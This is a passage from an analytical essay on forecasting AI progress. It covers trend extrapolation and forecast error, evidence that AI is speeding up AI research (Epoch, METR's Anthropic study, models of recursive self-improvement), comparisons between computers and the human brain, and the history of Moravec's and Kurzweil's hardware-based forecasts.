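| Years ahead | Solar modules (K = 0.15) | Transistors (K = 0.24) | DNA sequencing (K = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
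| 5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 20 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 150 |

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Each year, solar modules became about 10 per cent cheaper and the cost of DNA sequencing more than halved. Time horizons have grown faster than any cost in the data set has fallen, which suggests that AI belongs nearer the right-hand column. This is only a guess, since a time horizon is not a cost. If it is correct, a five-year forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of 20, or more than four doublings. At seven months per doubling, the forecast date of a milestone would be wrong by about two and a half years.

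Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tended to come in runs. The table doesn't correct for this, so it is somewhat optimistic. With the correction, they estimated a 5 per cent chance that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

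These results contain only slight evidence of levelling off. Forecasts of up to 11 years were not significantly biased in either direction. Over longer periods, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though far fewer technologies had records that long.

The choice of data may have hidden some slowdowns. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved over the whole period recorded for them. That removed nuclear power, whose costs rose, and might have removed technologies that improved for a while and then stopped. Many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so they don't cover what happened afterwards. The data support extending an exponential for a few years with wide error bars, but they are weaker evidence about how often such trends end.

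Farmer and Lafond also found that forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to the 16 years they tested in most detail. If growth rates had shifted often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. For AI, this finding favours forecasting with the seven-month doubling time measured since 2019 over the faster rate since 2024, unless reasoning models changed the rate permanently.

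## The case that progress is speeding up

METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than before. Anyone who extends the trend needs to know whether that change was real and whether the pace will rise again. Companies began to train reasoning models in 2024, and they now use AI to help build better AI. Either development could have raised the pace. Reasoning models might have raised it only once, whereas AI that improves AI could keep raising it.

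### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight growth curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's 50 per cent time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon, so on that measure an upward bend means faster-than-exponential growth.

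Epoch scored the curves by hindcasting. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date and measured how far the curve's predictions missed over the following six months. Then it added the next model to the data and repeated the process.

On three of the measures, a single straight line predicted worse than curves that allow for a speed-up. The best predictor across these three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the test is stronger evidence that progress sped up than it is for any particular curve. The choice of curve matters a great deal for forecasts, because two straight lines imply that the doubling time of horizons fell once and will now stay constant, while a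 hyperbola implies that it will keep shrinking until it reaches zero at a fixed date.

The test also slightly favored the pair of lines compared with real forecasting, because Epoch chose the split after reasoning models had appeared. Someone forecasting in June 2024 could not have drawn the second line.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not prepared models for these conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much, or at all.

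### Could the tests have caused the bend?

Lewis's objection to the ECI, that newer benchmarks may separate models more finely, applies here too. If benchmarks from about 2024 onwards did this, the index could start rising faster even if the models kept improving at a constant rate. FrontierMath, for example, came out in 2024 and is part of Epoch's mathematics index.

The statistical method allows for some of this, because it gives each benchmark or question its own slope. But it has to estimate the slope from models that took both old and new tests, and the older of these models score close to zero on the new ones. For example, three models, A, B and C, might each improve on the last by one unit of true ability. If A scores 1 per cent on a new test and B scores 2.7 per cent, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of about 2.7, and the method treats that factor as one unit. If the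 test follows the assumed logistic curve, C will score 7 per cent. But if scores climb more steeply once a model has mastered the basics, C might score 17 per cent. Its odds would then be more than seven times B's, which the method would count as two units. Progress would seem to have become twice as fast, although each model improved by the same amount.

Epoch repeated the analysis using only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and again using daily values, which stop more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. It also checked whether dropping single models or short stretches of data changed which curve predicted best. The main conclusion held in every version of the data, so minor model variants and a busier release schedule do not explain it. However, every check used the same assumed shape for the scoring curve, so none of them can rule out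 the effect in the example.

Finer tests could have exaggerated the bend in the ECI and the mathematics index, but they hardly explain the one in time horizons. METR gives old and new models the same tasks, so no new test joins the series in 2024. The kink that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data would also make growth look too fast up to 2024 and too slow afterwards, and so understate the acceleration.

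### When AI helps to build AI

AI models now write code, run experiments and analyse the results for the companies that develop them. If this leads to better training methods, the next models will be more useful to researchers, who will find further improvements sooner. Many writers call this recursive self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

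An explosion need not follow, because each improvement can make the next one harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R be research effort, which includes people's work and the computing they use for experiments. The growth rate of A is then

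(dA/dt) / A = cR^λ / A^β

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how quickly further gains become harder. If effort stays constant, growth slows as A^β rises. Growth stays steady only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means A grows λ/β times as fast as R. This ratio, r, is the return to research.

Now suppose that AI does part of the research. If the number of people and chips is fixed, effort still rises as algorithms improve, say as R = A^θ. Substituting this gives

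(dA/dt) / A = cA^(λθ − β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λθ is greater than β, that is, if rθ is greater than 1. rθ is the strength of the feedback loop. When rθ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency takes at three strengths, assuming λ and β are both 1 and the first doubling takes eight months.

| Strength of the loop | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
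|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 18.4 | 24.3 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.4 | 8 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

At a strength of 0.6, each doubling of efficiency raises research effort by 52 per cent, but the next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes 1.32 times as long. At a strength of 1.4, each doubling multiplies effort by 2.6, so the next takes only 0.76 times as long. Infinitely many doublings, including the first, then fit into 33 months, after which the formula gives infinite efficiency. Growth would depart from the formula before then, for instance because researchers ran out of chips for their experiments.

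Because companies keep adding people and chips, even a weak loop speeds up progress. An outside improvement makes AI better at research, which brings a further improvement rθ times as large, which brings another, and so on. Together they add up to 1/(1 − rθ) times the first improvement. If outside inputs grow steadily, effective compute will therefore eventually grow 1/(1 − rθ) times as fast as it would have without the loop. A loop strength (rθ) of 0.5 doubles the growth rate. So even if AI has doubled the pace of AI research, that doesn't show that an explosion has begun, because a loop with half the strength an explosion requires would eventually produce the same doubling.

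### Estimating the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close the industry is to "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI alone makes progress speed up, with no growth in staff or computing power. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and computing power, which puts r, the ratio of the two growth rates, at about 1. They also estimate that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.718. For the feedback loop to reach a strength of 1, those 6.5 points must also multiply research effort by e, which is about 15 per cent more research for each point.

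They estimated the actual gain per point by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. The strength of the loop is therefore 0.09 × 6.5, or roughly 0.6.

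Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean Anthropic valued its AI as much as having technical staff who worked four times as fast without it, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay calls this very unlikely. Even if it were true, people's work is only part of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up a third of the cost of training models. If the same share holds for research, quadrupling the work would raise total effort by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or 1.6, which is 3 per cent per point.

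However, the 15 per cent threshold may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only this input in their formula raises r to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent gain. The conclusion that the loop cannot yet sustain itself therefore depends on inputs that nobody outside the companies can measure well. The gain per point is probably rising, so an average since February 2025 may understate what the newest models contribute.

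Records of how much code people produce don't settle the matter either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. From this figure, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as useful per line as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled what a researcher achieves under all the standard economic models he tried. Others at METR disagree, and the calculation no longer holds if AI writes longer code for the same job.

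### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff tried to measure the speed-up from inside Anthropic, where they worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They examined data on unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them. METR published the results on 5 November.

Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, the AECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main finding that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

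The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said the lower figure might be because Anthropic had understated its earlier scores or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is an error.

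Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up is higher than the 1.7 given earlier in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that the public cannot use. The blog thezvi points out that with public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped when Claude Mythos appeared and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. This may partly explain why Epoch's index, which relies on models that outsiders can test, has shown no similar change in 2026.

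The 1.9-fold speed-up also depends on its baseline, the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, came out about halfway through that period, so the baseline averages slower progress before reasoning models and faster progress after them. Some of the speed-up may be the same acceleration that Epoch found, measured a second time. METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

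METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to the use of AI, but calls this figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Other possible causes include extra staff and better training data. METR had data on some of these, but readers cannot check how it weighed them. METR states at the top of the report that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations.

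Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much. An outside group's verdict is more credible than a company's claim about itself, but it is still much weaker evidence than a result other researchers can reproduce.

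### Why a twelvefold gain for staff can mean twofold progress

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents gave them little thought and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

Suppose half of a research project is waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 0.54, of its former time, so research goes only 1.85 times as fast. Even if the other half took no time, research would only double in speed. These proportions are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs the other 10 per cent. If companies cannot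 obtain chips for experiments much faster, each new model will speed up research by less than the last one did.

METR saw no sign that a serious shortage of data, ideas, or chips for experiments or training would occur in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

### How the estimates fit together

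Anthropic's own estimates were lower than METR's. In its August Risk Report, the company said that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, 2026). The confidential version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) puts its central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi.

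According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public August report understated the overall acceleration. But Anthropic's August figure compared its research with what its staff would achieve today without AI, while METR's figure of 1.9 compared progress with the company's own past. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it accounts for a rise to about 1.7, which is consistent with "not yet twice as fast".

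METR's result doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues either. In the simple model, growth that settles at 1.9 times its former rate implies a loop with a strength of 0.47, and a threefold speed-up implies 0.67. Both are too weak to sustain an acceleration, and both are close to the 0.6 that follows from the 9 per cent estimate. But this calculation assumes that growth has settled. With a loop stronger than 1, the speed-up would also reach 1.9 and then keep rising, so we can't distinguish the two cases from a single measurement. If the speed-up keeps growing while staff and computing power grow no faster than before, that will be evidence of the stronger loop.

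The loop depends on the research AI actually does, so Naam's finding that the 80 per cent horizon of OpenAI's agents has grown slowly is a reason for caution. Researchers who cannot rely on an agent for short tasks must keep checking its work, so they gain less from a better model than its benchmark scores suggest.

AI may also speed up some parts of development but not others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can cause a temporary spurt of growth. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and that AI can improve only one of them, perhaps because a program can check the results. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost from 1 to 0.55, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient overall. The next tenfold improvement cuts the cost only to 0.505. Anyone measuring progress during the spurt would see it accelerate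 rapidly, but total efficiency could never more than double unless people or AI also improved the other process.

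## Comparing today's machines with the brain

A single AI chip already performs enough operations per second to do the work of a human brain, according to a widely used estimate. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) reasoned mainly from the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. He found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough, and more likely than not that 10^15 would be, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent.

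The table compares the brain with one Nvidia H100 chip and with some very large AI systems.

| | Human brain | One H100 | Large AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (FLOP/s) | 10^15 (range 10^13 to 10^17) | 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^21 (Colossus 2) |
| Learning (FLOP) | 10^24 in 30 years (range 10^22 to 10^26) | 3 × 10^22 a year | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |
| Connections | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses | room for 8 × 10^10 one-byte numbers | 10^12 parameters (Kimi K2) |
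| Words met | 3 × 10^8 in 30 years | – | 10^13 (Kimi K2) |
| Power | 20 watts | 700 watts | about 10^9 watts (Colossus 2) |

The table includes Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, because Moonshot published the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, two figures that most leading developers keep secret.

### Speed

A cluster of 100,000 H100s can in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, or about 10^15 per chip, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues). Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, therefore matches 1.5 million brains at Carlsmith's central estimate, 150 million at the bottom of his range and 15,000 at the top. When he wrote, a V100 chip that cost about $10,000 already exceeded the bottom of the range, at 10^14 FLOP/s, and Japan's billion-dollar Fugaku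 supercomputer exceeded the top, at 4 × 10^17.

These speeds depend on numerical precision. An H100 is about fifteen times slower with 64-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, and twice as fast with 8-bit ones. Signals in the brain are noisy, so low precision is probably good enough, but nobody has shown how low the precision can be.

They are also peak speeds, which a chip reaches only if data arrive fast enough. To write each word for a single user, a chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters, the learned strengths of its connections, from memory. Each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is typically used in two operations, so the chip performs about one operation per byte. An H100 reads roughly 3.4 × 10^12 bytes a second, which limits it to about a third of 1 per cent of its peak. Companies get round this limit by serving many users at once, so that the chip uses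 each parameter many times per reading. The brain avoids this transfer because its synapses both store information and process signals.

Memory and communication speeds have been falling further behind computing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak computing speed has tripled, while the rate at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the rate at which they exchange data has grown 1.4-fold. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't account for this gap because he assumed memory and communication would be adequate.

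### Memory

Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of synapses in the human brain at 100 to 1,000 trillion. At one byte each, they would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. One H100 chip can match the brain's computing speed, but it has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the brain's connections would take 1,250 to 12,500 chips.

Even a simulation of a mouse brain runs into this limit. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple one needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes.

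Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, 100 to 1,000 times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. Learning changes the strength of both, but a synapse also grows weaker or stronger for a few seconds after use, and one number may not describe it fully. A language model also applies the same parameters to every word of a text, whereas a synapse connects two particular cells. Many synapses serve movement and the senses, which a text model doesn't need. Language models can recall more facts than any person despite having fewer connections, so the number of connections is a poor guide to how much a system knows.

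### A lifetime of learning

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds. A brain that does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s therefore gets through

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

by the age of 30. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, or 20 and 500 lifetimes. At the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, of which GPT-4 used a fifth, while Grok 4 used five lifetimes.

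The calculation counts all brain activity as learning, including what controls breathing and walking. If only a tenth of brain activity contributes to learning, machines have used ten times as many lifetimes as the calculation gives.

People also learn from far less text. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in 30 years. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 35,000 times as much text, and the same person would need about a million years to get through it. There is a similar gap outside language. Carlsmith mentions that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, played about 5 million games in training. A person who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000.

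People also learn through their senses, but the volume of visual data can't be the main reason they need so few words, because people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason without any. At a common estimate of 10 million bits a second, an eye sends the brain about 800 terabytes during the waking hours of 30 years, while Kimi K2's training text comes to about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. Much of what the eye sends is repetitive, however.

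Evolution is a better candidate, because a newborn's brain already has specialised regions and ways of learning that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and the 10^24 figure includes none of that. Still, the human genome is too small to specify the strength of every synapse. It has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, or 750 megabytes, while one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes, over 100,000 times more. Evolution's contribution is therefore closer to designing a network and its training method than to supplying a trained model. AI developers do that design work too, and the training compute of a finished model leaves out most of their failed experiments.

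### Power

The brain runs on about 20 watts and an H100 on up to 700. If both deliver 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain is 35 times as energy-efficient. This comparison is no more certain than the estimate of the brain's speed. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range for that speed, the chip is about three times as efficient as the brain, and at the top the brain is 3,500 times as efficient as the chip.

A brain running on 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years. If xAI had trained Grok 4 entirely on H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the chips alone would have used about 240 million kilowatt-hours, more than 40,000 times as much. But a developer can copy a trained model to any number of computers, while every person has to learn from the beginning. Divided among 100 million users, the training energy would come to 2.4 kilowatt-hours each.

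The brain's energy efficiency doesn't protect human workers from competition with machines. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an H100 costs 7 cents an hour, far less than human wages. Power use matters more to companies that want to run a million chips in one place.

### Simulating a brain

Neuroscientists have used supercomputers to model brains cell by cell. Most large simulations treat each neuron, or nerve cell, as a single point that adds up incoming signals and fires when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed ones divide the cell into many compartments and calculate the electrical currents between them. The 2013 figures below come from RIKEN (2013), the Japanese research institute that ran the K computer, and the 2021 and 2024 figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

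| Year | What was simulated | Neurons | Synapses | Model of each neuron | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | General network | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | point | 2,400 |
| 2021 | Human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | point | 578 |
| 2024 | Human-scale brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point | 65 to 119 |
| 2025 | Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | hundreds of compartments | 32 |
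| 2026 | Human-scale brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point | not given |

The latest of these ran on China's LineShine supercomputer. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a sustained speed of 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 24 times Carlsmith's central estimate. That is about 1 per cent of the combined peak of the 18,432 nodes used, which is 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Neurons fire rarely and their targets are scattered across the machine, so it spends much of its time moving small pieces of data.

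According to Futurism, a team led by Markus Diesmann, who also led the 2013 simulation, has since shown that Germany's JUPITER supercomputer could run a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections.

These networks are as large as a brain but contain nothing a brain has learned. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to set how densely regions connect, but they had no map of the individual connections to copy, so they drew those connections and their strengths at random. The strengths never change, so the network cannot learn. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. When the data were released, people had fully checked only 104 of the piece's roughly 16,000 cells.

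The mouse simulation has similar gaps. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre in Seattle, told GeekWire that it lacks plasticity (the brain's ability to change its own connections), the effects of chemicals that adjust activity across whole regions, and detailed sensory input. He stressed that being able to run such a model doesn't make it complete or accurate.

Simulating neurons in detail also takes a great deal of computation. A point neuron needs as little as 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, so 86 billion of them need about 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, before counting synapses. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the mouse simulation. Running it in real time would take 32 times that, and the human cortex has roughly 1,800 times as many neurons as the simulation. With the same computation per neuron, simulating a human cortex in real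 time would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 400,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the entire brain.

The two figures measure different things. Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to perform the brain's tasks by any method, while a simulation has to reproduce the cells' behaviour whether or not a task depends on it. Calculators match people at arithmetic, and language models write essays, without modelling neurons.

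The worm *C. elegans* shows that simulating a nervous system is limited more by gaps in biological knowledge than by computing power. Biologists have had a map of the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986, and an ordinary laptop could run a detailed model of all of them. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and by 2025 the best models reproduced only specific behaviours. Researchers still don't know enough about how each cell responds and how the connections change.

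### Why enough hardware was not enough

Matching the brain's estimated speed of 10^15 FLOP/s did not by itself produce human-level AI. A supercomputer first reached that speed in 2008, when no program could reliably describe an ordinary photograph. Single chips reached it in 2022, but in October 2026 OpenAI's agents finished only 35 per cent of four- to eight-hour tasks from the company's researchers without help.

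That doesn't refute the estimate, which is of how much computation would be enough given the right software. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough but nobody has written the right program, we would see much the same results as if the true requirement were 10^18. However, a machine that matched people at nearly all cognitive work while running at 10^15 FLOP/s would prove that this speed is enough.

Many AI systems run far below that speed. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter and 50 tokens a second, it needs about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s to answer one user, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Long texts add to this, and the leading models may be much larger. Still, the failures of a model that uses a third of 1 per cent of 10^15 FLOP/s are no evidence that 10^15 is too little. Where such a model matches people, as in translating ordinary text,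 less than 10^15 FLOP/s has been enough.

The training figures are stronger evidence that today's software is worse than the brain's. If a lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, Grok 4's developers used 500 times as much and still did not get a system that can do everything an adult can. The brain's way of learning, including whatever evolution built into it, would then be far better than theirs. But if a lifetime takes 10^26 FLOP, machines did not pass that figure until 2025, and Grok 4 used only five times as much, so the methods may not be so much worse. Carlsmith's range includes both figures, and the record of AI so far can't show which is closer to the truth.

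The record is clearest as evidence against using the estimate as a forecast. Someone who expected human-level AI as soon as any computer reached 10^15 FLOP/s would have been at least 18 years too early, or at least four years too early if they had waited for a single chip to reach that speed. The estimate gives no reason to prefer either rule, and predicting a date also requires an assumption about how long it takes to create the software once the hardware exists. Carlsmith made no such assumption, and warned that his figures did not imply that AI would match the brain any time soon.

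## Forecasts that set a date from brain-equivalent hardware

Forecasters who date human-level AI from the brain's computing power use an argument with three premises:

1. The brain does the equivalent of X operations per second.
2. Computers that reach X will cost P or less by year Y.
3. Once researchers can afford such computers, the software will follow soon.

The first two premises give a date by simple arithmetic. If a budget of P buys C operations per second today, and that amount doubles every T years, the wait is

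T × log₂(X / C)

The date depends on the logarithm of X, so large errors in X move it less than one might expect. If chip performance per dollar grows 49 per cent a year, a tenfold error moves the date by just under six years, and Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s corresponds to a spread of 23 years. The choice of price matters as much, because it also takes 23 years for the same performance to fall from $10 million to $1,000. But the formula leaves out the third premise, so a forecaster who is right about the hardware can still be wrong about the AI.

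### Moravec's estimates, 1976 to 1998

In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec was trying to make a vehicle use a television camera to steer around obstacles. His program needed several minutes to process each picture, as he explained in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, and he concluded that AI's main problem was slow computers. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second. That makes 4 × 10^13 bits per second, which he rounded to a million times the power of the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories.

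A $1,000 computer was then nearly as powerful as a PDP-10, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. Moravec expected computing to become 100 times cheaper in five years and another ten times cheaper in the next five. Human equivalence would therefore cost $1 million in 1986.

Prices fell much more slowly. The fastest computer of 1985, the Cray-2, cost more than $10 million and did roughly 10^9 operations a second, a thousandth of the power of a million PDP-10s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described a machine that Virginia Tech had just built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. It exceeded 10^13 operations a second. At that price, a million dollars bought the power of a million PDP-10s nearly two decades later than forecast.

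Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, already disputed the third premise. He thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a file that carries McCarthy's initials, he doubted that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also proposed a way to test whether only speed was missing. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process a picture of a million points in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. If Moravec was right, he could let a program run for that long and show that it understood the picture.

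Moravec's essay partly answers this. Researchers have to try many programs before they find a good one, and Moravec often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped. He couldn't test ideas that made the program 10 or 100 times slower. Faster computers would therefore speed up the search for software, even if a slow computer could run the finished program. Later history supports both men. Researchers had neural networks long before they had the computers to train large ones, but they also needed new ideas, such as the transformer, which appeared only in 2017.

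In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations a second. He compared the retina with computer-vision programs and scaled the result up to the whole brain by number of neurons. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he scaled by volume instead, which gave 10^14. The table compares the hardware dates forecast by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with what happened.

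| Forecast | Operations per second | Hardware forecast | Hardware reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | a million PDP-10s, about 10^12 | $1 million by 1986 | about 2003 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million before 2010 | by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 by 2030 | by 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | supercomputer by about 2008 | 2005 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 in the 2020s | about 2024, speed only |
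| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | about $6,000 by 2019 | not yet |

Moravec's later forecasts of hardware dates were good. Sony's PlayStation 5, a $500 games console released in 2020, does about 10^13 FLOP/s. IBM's Blue Gene passed 10^14 in 2005, and Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* puts the price of one such machine at $30 million. By 2024 a $999 graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4080 Super, could exceed 10^14 on the 16-bit numbers used in AI.

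The card still has too little memory to meet Moravec's full requirement. He believed that computers and the brain both had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, so his machine would need 100 terabytes, while the card has 16 gigabytes.

Moravec expected human-level ability to arrive later than the hardware for it. In *Mind Children* he predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, by 2038, and in 1999 he gave 2040 for a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities. Neither date has arrived. His article *Rise of the Robots* also predicted that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people, with mental abilities similar in many ways to a lizard's. The nearest equivalents in 2010 were slow research prototypes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar hardware argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) and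 expected superhuman AI in the first third of this century, which has not ended yet.

Moravec supported the third premise with the history of computer vision. Programs running at a million instructions a second could follow a white line, and at 100 million they could follow a road. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he wrote that computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. However, his examples stopped at 10 billion instructions a second, so extending the pattern to human-level AI meant assuming that it would hold up to his estimate for the brain, which was 10,000 times higher.

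Moravec also misjudged who would pay. In 1998 he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when human labor was so cheap, so AI would have to wait for $1,000 machines. Companies now spend billions of dollars on computers for AI because they can copy a trained model as often as they like. Moravec had seen this advantage in the same article, where he described factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, that would train software for copying into large numbers of robots.

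### Kurzweil's predictions and his bet

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and used 10^16 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Both books give 2029 as the date for machines with human-level intelligence.

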